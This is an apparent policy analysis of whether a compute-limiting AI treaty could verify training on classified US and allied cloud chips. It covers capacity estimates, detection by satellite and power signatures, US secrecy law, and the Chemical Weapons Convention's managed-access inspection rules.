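Nobody can yet reliably check what chips behind an air gap are computing. If an agreement exempted classified chips, its limits would therefore hold only while frontier training stayed on commercial chips. Developers use commercial chips now because training on them is cheaper and easier, and they have no legal reason to move. An agreement that capped training on monitored chips but exempted classified ones would give developers a reason to move their training to classified facilities.

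Work in a classified facility could be training a new model from scratch, training a finished model further, or only running one, and the risk differs for each.

### Public evidence of classified training

The classified use of AI models, as opposed to their training, is well documented. Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* that the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements are for deployment.

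In March 2026, further training was at the planning stage. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, citing MIT Technology Review, describes talks about secure data centres where companies such as OpenAI and xAI could train copies of their models on classified material. At the time, the models could read classified documents but not learn from them. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials wanted to try the models on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that the training could help the models give better answers about situations that resemble past events that were never made public.

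Other evidence also points to further training. OpenAI's released contract papers mention the "refinement" of models for national security, and Amazon offers agencies tools for training and customising models. In a description quoted by Defense One (2026), defence startups adapt open models for classified settings and "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI".

All of these accounts concern models already trained elsewhere. They are poor evidence about whether full training runs happen on classified computers, because a government wouldn't announce a run it wanted to keep secret.

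### How large a run would fit

Amazon plans to build 1.3 gigawatts of government capacity, divided among several regions. The total is larger than the 1,037 megawatts at Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, lists as the largest known AI data centre by power. As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a single training run was 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

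If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts with cooling, slightly more than the 1.3 kilowatts implied by Scher and Thiergart's figure for 100,000 H100s, the 1.3 gigawatts would power about 930,000 chips. If each chip also works at the rate used earlier for the H100, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would do 3.7 × 10^20 useful operations a second and reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 16 days.

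The classified share is unknown, so the table gives several possibilities.

| Classified share of the 1.3 gigawatts | Chips | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 | Time to 5 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 930,000 | 3 days | 16 days | 5 months |
| Half | 465,000 | 6 days | 31 days | 10 months |
| A tenth | 93,000 | 31 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| A hundredth | 9,300 | 10 months | 4 years | 43 years |

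The last column allows for growth, because no public estimates exist for the closed frontier models of 2026 and they may have taken far more computing than the 2025 figure. If they took ten times as much, a tenth of Amazon's planned capacity would be too little to keep up with the frontier, but it could still exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP within a month.

The result also depends on the chips' efficiency. At the 2 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier for Amazon's plan, the full 1.3 gigawatts would power 650,000 chips, which would take 22 days to reach the 2025 figure. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.3 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing at New Carlisle and 0.85 at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, though the Colossus 2 figure apparently excludes cooling. At 0.85 kilowatts, 1.3 gigawatts would match 1.5 million H100s and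 take less than ten days.

The calculation generously assumes that every chip works on a single run. Agencies will want most of their chips for daily work, and air gaps will separate the regions. But Amazon is only one supplier. According to Edwards, Oracle says it operates ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, some of them for secret and top-secret work.

Further training needs much less compute. In the earlier example, the developer used 10^24 FLOP to tune a copy of its model on intelligence reports. 93,000 chips would finish that in under eight hours, and even a hundredth of Amazon's planned capacity could do it in about three days.

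### What would keep a full run out

A developer that moved a full training run into a classified region would have to do without many of its staff. A thousand or more people may work on a frontier model. A classified project wouldn't need all of them, but anyone without a clearance couldn't work on it, and those who did couldn't freely ask the others for help.

Software would be another problem. Engineers keep changing the code during a long training run to fix faults and test improvements. In an air-gapped region, each change from outside would need a security review.

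The Pentagon's replacement of Claude suggests that this can be slow even with finished models. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that a senior official conceded in February 2026 that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it would take more than a month just to start moving military operations in Iran to other products.

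The rollout of AI models was slow on unclassified systems too. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, but ChatGPT and Grok didn't join Google's Gemini there until 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). An official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. Contract disputes and approvals caused some of these delays, so a project with the president's backing might go much faster.

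Training text is compact enough to carry into a classified facility. At 4 bytes a token, 15 trillion tokens would take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large drives. But developers also learn from how customers use their models, and they train models on tasks that involve live websites and outside software. An air-gapped region would need substitutes for both.

The cost is high, but a government could pay it. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 350 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that is roughly $1 billion, as much as all the JWCC obligations GovTribe counted up to September 2026. A developer normally expects to recover the cost by selling the model, but it couldn't sell the public a model trained on secret data, and even a model trained only on public data would need official permission to leave the region. So the government would probably have to pay the full cost. The Pentagon has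 asked Congress for far more than this, $29.5 billion for AI computing in the 2027 fiscal year, according to *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026).

### What would draw training in

These costs look high mainly because commercial clusters are available. If an agreement enforced a limit of 10^26 FLOP on commercial chips, a government that wanted a larger model would no longer have a cheaper place to train it. So the present lack of interest is weak evidence of how governments and developers would behave under such a limit.

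The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has called for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, discusses this call and cautions that such a project would be hard to set up and secure. A classified cloud region already has some of what the project would need, including vetted staff, guarded rooms and no connection to the internet.

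A military would also have reason to keep its most valuable cluster secret in wartime. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iran has attacked an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, and that Iranian state media claimed the site supported American military and intelligence operations. It also notes that data centres are costly to conceal, so a government might be able to hide what a large cluster does but not the cluster itself.

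Training would most likely move into classified facilities gradually. Once an agency relies on a model that has learned from secret documents, it will want to tune each new version on such documents too. That requires keeping training software, cleared engineers and chips inside the classified cloud region all the time, which removes much of the difficulty of a larger training run. Each round of tuning could be slightly larger than the last, so frontier training could move there without the government ever deciding to move it.

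### What outsiders could still see

Koopmanschap and Barten's taxonomy of enforcement methods starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. Inspectors have to keep monitored sites within the rules, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find any hidden chips. A known but exempt region doesn't fit this scheme, because a rival could know exactly where it is and still not know what its chips were doing.

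Most methods for finding hidden sites are old. Wasil and colleagues had collected them by 2024, along with precedents from other fields. For example, the Open Nuclear Network used commercial satellite images to reveal maintenance and possible expansion at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Wasil and colleagues wanted warnings to be reliable and to arrive before the violator gained a meaningful advantage.

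Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate how small a site must be to escape detection. The times in the table use the same rate as before.

| Size in H100s | Power | What shows from outside | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment too large for an ordinary building of that size | 10 months | 3 days |
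| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years | 10 months |

Cooling explains most of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a building that small with cooling towers stands out. An automated image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

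There were only four of those, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But if a state actively hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undiscovered sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Outside detection therefore works much better for a high limit than a low one. A site too small for satellites to pick out would need years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But the MIRI draft sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which a site with 1,000 chips could exceed in a month.

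A tenth of Amazon's planned capacity is 130 megawatts, far above the threshold for detection by satellite. Scher and colleagues compare the power lines that large data centres need to those of aluminium smelters, which show up even in public satellite images. Because construction takes time, a rival would probably see a large new classified site before anyone could train on it. But it wouldn't see an agency switch chips it had already installed to training.

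**Chip sales.** Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are in China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. These records would help reveal a large secret purchase, but not whether Amazon had moved 93,000 of its own chips from its commercial cloud to a classified region.

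Most chips are harder to locate. Epoch AI's catalogue of large sites covers only 15 percent of the world total, and the organisation warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

**Staff.** If many of a developer's training engineers got clearances and stopped publishing, outsiders might notice. This would be weak evidence that training had moved into classified facilities, because developers already need cleared engineers to support the models they have delivered. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include whistleblower protection, but only two would track where AI researchers work.

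Wasil and colleagues cite the American programme that rewards people for reporting financial fraud. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. But an engineer with a security clearance who reported a secret training run to a rival could expect prosecution instead.

A developer might use the results of classified training in its public models. If one of those models became much better than its monitored training could explain, inspectors would have reason to ask why. But the discrepancy would have to be large, because better training methods could explain a small one. It would also appear too late for inspectors to stop the training run. If the developer kept the model secret, the discrepancy might never appear, though the developer would lose the commercial income.

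**Official information.** Governments sometimes reveal useful details themselves, but the Pentagon may be getting less open. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in a renaming that President Trump ordered, and that experts have urged it to publish the kind of information its predecessor did.

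### Recognising training by its power use

None of these clues shows directly that a known site has started training, but a power meter might. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between intense computing and a less demanding exchange of updates, so the site's electricity use rises and falls in the same rhythm. A site that only answers requests has no steady rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times.

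*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar that can follow this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations where the operator wasn't trying to hide training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. In simulations of the most successful form of concealment tested, the method still detected at least 87 percent of runs over a full day. In small experiments, that form of concealment also required roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model.

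If these results hold up in practice, inspectors could check a classified site for training without trusting the chips or seeing any data, because the meter sits on a power cable. At a region with its own electricity supply, the meter could be installed outside the fence and report only "training" or "no training". In the day-long test, the false-alarm rate was 0.1 percent, or about one false alarm every three years if inspectors ran the test daily.

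Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. In their main simulations, the training run took nine-tenths of the power used for AI, so a smaller run at a busy site could be much harder to find. Other equipment with a similar cycle can also set off the alarm. And because an agency may be allowed to tune its own models, an alarm wouldn't necessarily mean it had broken the agreement. Like other power sensors, the meter would also reveal something about when the site was busy.

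### What each view has to assume

People who want a complete exemption have to assume that frontier training will stay commercial or that the classified share will stay small. If the classified share of Amazon's plan were a hundredth, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take more than four years, and the exemption would do little to weaken a limit at that level. If the share were half, the run would take a month. Supporters can fairly say that outsiders would notice the construction of very large new sites, but training could also use chips that are already installed, and without a declaration nobody outside would know how many there were.

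A declaration would let negotiators cap the number of exempt chips that can be connected. To make a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP take at least two years, the cap would have to be about 20,000 H100s. The planned federal "AI factories", with 100,000 chips, could finish the same run in about five months if all the chips worked together. The United States would have to divide or shrink a project it has already announced, or persuade its rival to accept a shorter warning. Negotiators would also have to lower the cap as chips and training methods improved.

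No practical limit on a facility's computing capacity would prevent further training, because even a few hundred chips can do a useful amount of it. This is the best argument for extending verification to classified computing. But supporters of verification would have to say how much further training an agency may do, and a power meter can't measure that precisely. Inspectors would need records from inside the site and a legal right to see them.

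## Whether inspectors could lawfully enter

No foreign inspector has a legal right to enter a classified hall in an American data centre. Most of the barriers are the executive branch's own rules, which a president could remove by signing an order. The main exceptions are the restrictions on nuclear weapons data, which Congress controls, and the company's constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

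### Who may see a secret

Under US Executive Order 13526, people can have access to classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, which usually means cleared, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know the information. To meet the last condition, an official must decide that they require it for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". The definition doesn't specify whose government, so an official could probably apply it to a treaty inspection that the president had approved.

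But a foreign inspector might not need a clearance. Under another clause, an agency can pass classified information to a foreign government if the president directs it to, if a statute allows it, or if the agency that produced the information consents. The clause also covers international organisations made up of governments, which would presumably include a treaty body. The president could therefore direct an agency to tell such a body how many chips are in a secret data hall without making the number public.

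The president could also have the number declassified. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the president makes the final decision under some declassification procedures and Congress does under others. But declassifying the number would reveal it to every government, when only the treaty's members needed to know it.

The U.S. Code's *Procedures* (2014) requires the president to set rules on access by executive order or regulation, but lets the president decide much of their content. A later president could withdraw an inspector's access as easily as an earlier one granted it, so China would probably want the right of entry in a treaty or statute.

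In an emergency, the order also lets an agency head disclose classified information to people without clearances in response to an imminent threat to life. This might cover a warning to China about a model that had escaped its operators' control, but it wouldn't cover a routine inspection.

An agency can delay entry even by the government's own overseer, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). ISOO may review any agency's handling of classified information on site, but if the agency thinks that access would pose an exceptional risk, it can ask the president to refuse, and ISOO cannot enter until the president decides. For a special access programme, a type of compartment with extra protection, the agency can admit only ISOO's director and one other employee, or the director alone. A treaty that guaranteed a Chinese inspector entry within days would give that inspector a firmer right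 of entry than ISOO's director has.

The order was still in force on 17 August 2026, when ISOO (2026) issued new appeal procedures under it. It could change, however. In May the Public Interest Declassification Board (2026), which advises the president, told Congress that it had spent much of 2025 evaluating structural reforms to how the government manages classified information.

For a visit, the most important term in the order is "access", which it defines as the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information. An inspector who walks through a secret hall but can't see or hear anything classified doesn't have access. Whether an inspector could lawfully enter therefore depends mostly on what the host can cover in practice.

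### What binds the company

Once a cloud company has its facility clearance, it must follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). As of July 2026, this rule barred a contractor from disclosing classified information to a foreign person unless the contract provided for it and the agency responsible for the information had authorised it in writing. The Energy Department decides on disclosure of nuclear weapons data, the National Security Agency on encryption systems, and the Director of National Intelligence on compartmented intelligence. Access to a data hall that served several agencies might therefore need several written authorisations.

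A company can request a waiver of a requirement, but it can't act until the government approves. It also couldn't get the inspector in by sponsoring a clearance. The rule allows limited access for non-citizens with rare and urgently needed skills, but never to top-secret, intelligence or nuclear weapons information. Agencies can still grant access to anyone they choose, so the government could admit an inspector even though the rule stops Amazon from doing so.

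The limits on foreign ownership could matter more for devices than for visits. The government treats a company as under foreign influence if a foreign interest can "direct or decide issues" in its management or operations in a way that could expose secrets or harm a classified contract. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, such a company is ineligible for access until it puts suitable protections in place. According to Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328*, the February 2026 revision of the form for reporting these ties has nine questions, and a single "yes" leads to a government review.

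An inspector who only counts chips has no such power over the company, but a treaty body that could withhold the licences the company's chips needed, as in the offline-licensing design, might well have it. These rules are aimed mainly at shareholders, lenders and business partners, so applying them to a treaty body would be a stretch, though their wording is broad enough to allow it. Negotiators could avoid the problem by having an American agency issue the licences under the treaty.

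Rooms that hold compartmented intelligence must also meet the uniform physical and technical standards in *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) known as ICD 705. A separate directive covers who may see the intelligence. Visitors without clearances enter such rooms, for example to make repairs, after staff have hidden the classified material. They leave their phones outside and stay with an escort.

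In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered that all such rooms in the United States meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association (2026). Agencies that have to rebuild older rooms could put AI chips in a separate hall at the same time, which would make the chips much easier to count later.

The security of classified computers is also under tighter central control now. On 12 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that lets a committee led by the head of the National Security Agency issue binding directives to operators of classified systems (Hernandez 2026, *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems*). To attach a device to a classified cluster, an inspector would probably need that committee's approval or an order from the president.

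Unlike Executive Order 13526, the Atomic Energy Act is a statute, and the order expressly leaves the act's requirements in place. The act protects "Restricted Data," which includes the design of nuclear weapons. The United States can share this information with another country only in the ways the act permits, and military cooperation generally requires a formal agreement that Congress can review first. Britain has had such an agreement since 1958, but it is hard to imagine one with China.

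The act would apply to the secret cloud that AWS runs for the nuclear weapons agency. A count of the chips there reveals nothing about how to build a warhead, so the president could probably release it under the executive order. Inspectors who wanted to check some of the work by rerunning it would need the data itself, and the act would restrict their access to it.

| Barrier | What it requires | Who can lift it |
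|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Clearance, nondisclosure agreement and need to know, or an authorised release to a foreign government | The president; agencies can release their own information |
| Contractor rule | A contract term and a written release | The agency that controls the information |
| Foreign-influence rules | No unmitigated foreign power over classified work | The agency that oversees the company's clearance |
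| ICD 705 | An approved room | The Director of National Intelligence or the president |
| Atomic Energy Act | Sharing only in the ways the act permits | Congress, or the president through an agreement that Congress can review |
| Fourth Amendment to the Constitution | The owner's consent or, in most cases, a warrant | The company or a judge |

The form of the agreement therefore matters. A president who signed an agreement without Congress could direct agencies to release information, but couldn't override the Atomic Energy Act or fine a company that refused entry. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and Congress normally passes a separate act to put inspections into effect.

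### Managed access under the chemical treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most developed rules for inspecting secret sites. A member that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection of any place under the other's control, including a military base. The treaty's executive council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Otherwise, the inspection goes ahead under the convention's Verification Annex.

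The host gets at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors arrive in the country. The host can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. In the meantime, the inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles to prevent the removal of evidence.

**Shrouding.** The host may take sensitive papers out of offices and cover displays, stores and equipment.

Staff may log off computers and turn off instruments that display data. The host can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings or rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area.

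**Sampling.** The host may limit the analysis of a sample to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. The inspectors then learn whether a nerve agent is present, but not what else the plant makes.

If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way, such as lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. A government may protect its national security, but it may not use these protections to hide a violation.

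The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the two sides agree to extend it. More than 190 countries have accepted these rules, which is good evidence that some governments would let foreigners into a secret site. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments have tried the methods in exercises where the host wanted them to succeed, but nobody knows how well they would work against a host with something to hide.

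### How the United States kept the right to refuse

Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998, a year after the United States joined the treaty. Under the act, the government first asks a site's owner for consent. If the owner refuses, the government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection. A criminal warrant requires probable cause, so a judge must see evidence that a violation is likely.

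The need for a warrant could be a serious obstacle under an AI agreement. China's evidence of a secret training run might come from a spy or an intercepted message, and China would be reluctant to reveal either to an American judge. If it offered only a satellite image of cooling towers, the judge might reasonably refuse the warrant.

The act also lets the president deny any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The convention contains no such right, so a refusal could be legal in American courts and still break the treaty. Another provision forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad. These provisions allow the United States to block or weaken an inspection at several points, and other members could claim the same powers.

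The nuclear precedent is more restrictive. The United States' additional protocol with the IAEA, in force since 2009, gives the agency wider access to civilian nuclear activities, but not to activities "with direct national security significance" or to the places and information associated with them. The United States decides what falls under this exclusion. Unlike a state using paragraph 14 of the safeguards agreement, it doesn't have to report the total amount it has excluded.

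The United States accepted these inspections voluntarily, which helps explain the broad exclusion. The chemical treaty bans a whole class of weapons for everyone, so its members had more reason to insist on seeing military sites. An AI agreement that limited training for both superpowers would be closer to the chemical treaty in this respect, although American negotiators would probably ask for the same exclusion they have for nuclear inspections.

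### A visit to count the chips

Suppose an AI agreement has adopted the chemical treaty's procedure, and the hypothetical company's 20,000 exempt chips are in one top-secret hall. The government has declared the chips. Each rack holds 32, so the hall should have 625 racks. An inspector asks to count the chips.

Counting chips is awkward under managed access because the count itself may be classified. Covering the screens would not hide the number of racks. If it is classified, the president would have to direct the release of the count to the treaty body before the visit. An inspector who then found the declared 20,000 chips would learn no new secret.

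The release has to cover whatever number the inspector finds. If it covered only the declared 20,000 and the inspector found 24,000, the escorts would have a legal reason to confiscate the notes. Executive Order 13526 forbids classifying information to conceal violations of the law, but a dispute over whether that rule applied could last far longer than the visit.

Before inspectors enter, the agency's staff log off the terminals and cover encryption equipment, labels with agencies' names, and the small lights on the servers, whose flickering could show how busy the machines are. Removing many chips in that time would be difficult because the cluster weighs 325 tonnes, at about 130 kilograms for each server of eight chips, and inspectors would be watching the exits. The agency could, however, stop a forbidden training run within minutes.

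The inspector leaves all electronic devices outside, walks through the hall with an escort and counts 625 racks. A closed rack doesn't show how many chips it contains, so the inspector picks 55 at random. A technician shuts them down one at a time, opens the four servers in each and shows the chips. At ten minutes a server, this takes about 37 hours, well within the 84 allowed.

If the agency had put twice the declared number of chips into 32 of the racks, it would be hiding 1,024 chips, about 5 percent of the total. An inspector who opened 55 racks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 32. The hidden chips would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a sample of 55 racks is large enough for an agreement with that limit. It is too small for the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which the same chips would reach in a month.

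The inspector also needs to know that the agency hasn't borrowed the chips from another site for the day. It would help to compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's records and the lists from monitored sites. A security officer might object that a full list of serial numbers would help a rival work out which shipments went to the hall. The agency could instead deposit a sealed list before the visit, using a hash tree like the one described for activity records, and reveal only the entries for the 1,760 chips in the opened racks.

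| Question | What the host can show | What it covers | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there? | All 625 racks and the inside of 55 | Labels, lights and encryption equipment | Small differences in unopened racks |
| What type are they? | Model numbers in the opened racks | Most serial numbers | Whether a few other racks contain faster chips |
| Are there more nearby? | Other rooms, from the doorway | Papers and equipment in those rooms | Whether another building has undeclared chips |
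| Could they train a large model together? | Types of cable between the racks | Network addresses and settings | Whether engineers will change the cables later |
| What have they been computing? | Nothing | All data, models and activity records | Whether a forbidden training run took place |

The limit on the site's power connection would be a second check on extra chips in other rooms. But the inspector would need records to find out what the chips had computed, and covering those records would defeat the purpose of inspecting them.

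If the count is still classified, the contractor rule allows the inspector's notes to leave the country only through channels that both governments have approved, with an official representative on each side. An American official would probably read the notes before handing them over. The treaty would have to prevent that official from changing the count, perhaps by having both sides sign it before anyone left the hall.

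### The company between two duties

The cloud company owns the building and usually the chips, so it can consent to a search of its property, which removes the need for a warrant, but its consent doesn't authorise anyone to see classified information. If it let inspectors in without a written release, it could lose its clearance, and the employees responsible could face prosecution.

Amazon could also be penalised for refusing to let inspectors in. The 1998 chemical act makes it illegal to wilfully refuse an authorised inspection, and its original text set civil penalties of up to $25,000 a day. An AI act might have a similar penalty. Amazon would clearly rather pay the fine than lose its clearance, so the penalty would do little to get inspectors into a classified hall unless the government had already agreed to the visit.

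Handing over paperwork instead wouldn't avoid the conflict, because the company would still need the government's permission. Under the contractor rule, it may publish a contract's total value unless that figure would reveal the level of effort in a sensitive research area. A chip count could easily reveal that level of effort too.

The company's employees would need protection too. The company must report attempts to get unauthorised access to secrets, so an engineer who heard an inspector ask about the cluster's work might have to report the question. The engineer's nondisclosure agreement would still apply after they left.

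An implementing act could resolve most of this by putting the duty on the government. The agency would issue the release, supply the escorts and answer for any refusal, and the company would only have to admit inspectors when told to. Congress could protect the company from liability for following those instructions. The 1998 act already lets owners seek compensation from the US government if they lose trade secrets through an inspection. The Pentagon would also have to add a matching term to its cloud contracts, because the contractor rule requires one before a company can disclose classified information to a foreigner.

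### How far the law helps each view

If a president refused to admit inspectors to a classified region, this would mostly be a political choice, because the president controls most of the legal barriers. Supporters of a full exemption can say that American law keeps foreign inspectors out by default, and that the nuclear protocol is a direct precedent for leaving secret sites alone. However, in 1997 the United States joined a chemical treaty that covers military sites.

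Inspections of declared sites fit existing law best. The president would have to release the declaration, but no foreigner would have to enter the building to produce it, and a later visit would mainly confirm a count the treaty body already had. Congress would still have to pass an act providing for warrants and penalties, but it probably wouldn't have to change the Atomic Energy Act or the basic rules on clearances if inspectors only verified the count.

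Verifying what the chips compute would require much more, because the inspectors or their trusted cluster would need the agency's secret data. The president could authorise sharing that data for most intelligence work, but Congress would have to be involved for nuclear weapons data.

A U.S. inspection body could enter with far less legal change than a foreign one. The agencies that oversee contractors can already conduct unannounced reviews and examine every area under a company's control. These reviews check how the company protects secrets, so Congress or the president would have to add checking compliance with AI limits to the agencies' duties. The inspectors would also need authority over government agencies' own use of the chips, which contractor reviews don't cover. Cleared American officials could then read records that a foreign inspector couldn't, but China would still have to decide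 whether to believe their findings.

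## Which state answers for allied agencies on American clouds

American companies also build classified clouds for allied governments, usually on the ally's territory. American law doesn't settle who may enter those buildings. An agreement would need to specify which government declares the chips inside, which one admits inspectors, and which one is responsible if someone uses the chips for a forbidden training run.

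### Secret clouds outside the United States

In 2021 Britain's three intelligence agencies, GCHQ, MI5 and MI6, hired Amazon's cloud business to host top-secret material. Industry experts estimated the contract was worth £500 million to £1 billion over ten years, according to HSToday. The Irish Times' *Amazon strikes deal with UK spy agencies to host top-secret material* reported that all the agencies' data would stay in Britain, and FedScoop's *AWS inks cloud contract with UK spy agencies* reported that Amazon would not have access to the data. Most of this comes from anonymous sources, and GCHQ refused to comment on its suppliers, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld.

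Australia has been more open. In 2024 it announced that it would spend at least A$2 billion over ten years on a top-secret cloud that Amazon would build in Australia (Albanese and Marles, *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services to bolster national defence*). The country's ten intelligence agencies and its defence force will share the cloud (Office of National Intelligence, *Australian Government Announces Top Secret Cloud*). One aim is "deeper collaboration with the United States", so the machines will probably hold American secrets as well as Australian ones. In December 2025 the Australian Department of Defence (2025) signed a separate agreement with Google Australia, a local subsidiary, for an air-gapped cloud. The department said that Australia would keep control of critical defence assets and that all other details would stay confidential.

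Google has also sold the air-gapped version of its Distributed Cloud to three customers in Europe:

- **British Ministry of Defence.** In September 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced a £400 million contract. Critical data will stay on British territory, and Google will hire a team in Britain to manage the technology. The ministry will use the system to share intelligence with American forces, according to TechRound.
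- **German armed forces.** They will get two separate systems in their own data centres by the end of 2027, through the state-owned IT company BWI, according to heise online's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud*. BWI and Google have not published the cost. Google will have no access to the systems, as Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr* reported.
- **NATO.** In November 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced a "multi-million-dollar" contract with the alliance's communications agency. The system will serve a centre that studies the lessons of Russia's war in Ukraine, according to The Stack.

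None of these announcements gives the number of AI chips. The German systems may have few, because their main reported use is running SAP's logistics and administration software. Google's product is also authorised at IL6 for secret American data, according to Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. A monitoring device that worked on one of these systems might therefore work on the others.

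### Responsibility for places and for conduct

A state can be responsible for something because of where it happens or because of who does it. Arms-control treaties rely heavily on place. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member has duties regarding weapons it owns or possesses, and weapons in any place under its "jurisdiction or control". Jurisdiction covers a state's territory and the ships and aircraft registered there. The US government interprets control as extending to a state's military bases abroad and land it occupies, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

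The negotiators applied both words to places because they could not agree on what it meant to control an object. They disagreed, for example, about a chemical agent developed by a company that was located in one member but partly owned by another. American clouds abroad raise a similar problem, but the American claim to control would be even weaker because Amazon and Google are private companies.

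The *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001) set out the general rules on when a state is responsible for conduct. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote them. They are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them, and an AI agreement could set different rules.

Under Article 4, a state is responsible for its organs, such as an intelligence agency. Article 5 adds companies and other bodies that exercise governmental authority under the state's law. Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 16, a state that helps another break international law is responsible for its help if it knew the circumstances and if the act would also have been unlawful for the helping state to commit.

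### An Australian training run

Suppose the United States and Australia have both joined an agreement that uses the chemical treaty's wording and forbids unlicensed training runs above 10^26 FLOP. An American cloud company's Australian subsidiary owns and runs a classified data hall in Australia with 20,000 chips. An Australian intelligence agency uses the hall for a training run that passes the limit after about 145 days.

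Australia would have to declare the chips because they are on its territory, whoever owns them. The American government neither owns nor possesses them. But inspectors in the United States would also need Australia's declaration, to account for 20,000 chips that the company had bought but that were neither in its American data centres nor on Washington's list of exempt chips. If each government left these chips for the other to declare, they would be missing from the count. The agreement should therefore require the United States to report the export as well, so that inspectors can compare the two governments' figures.

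Australia would also be responsible for admitting inspectors. The subsidiary has to obey Australian law, so Australia could order it to open the building. But if the hall held American intelligence, Australia would be reluctant to let anyone in without asking the United States, which could then delay a visit in which it had no formal role.

Australia would be in breach, because the agency is one of its organs. If the subsidiary's engineers ran the training on the agency's instructions, their work would also count as Australia's act under Article 8. Article 6 would normally attribute the work of American government engineers to Australia if Australia had borrowed them and directed what they did. If the subsidiary's staff trained the model without the agency's knowledge, Australia could still be in breach of a duty to prevent such training on its territory.

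The United States would be responsible if one of its agencies had directed the run or had knowingly helped by supplying a partly trained model, but not merely because the company is American. An agreement could forbid more kinds of help than Article 16 does. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans members from assisting "anyone" "in any way" with a forbidden activity (text published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs).

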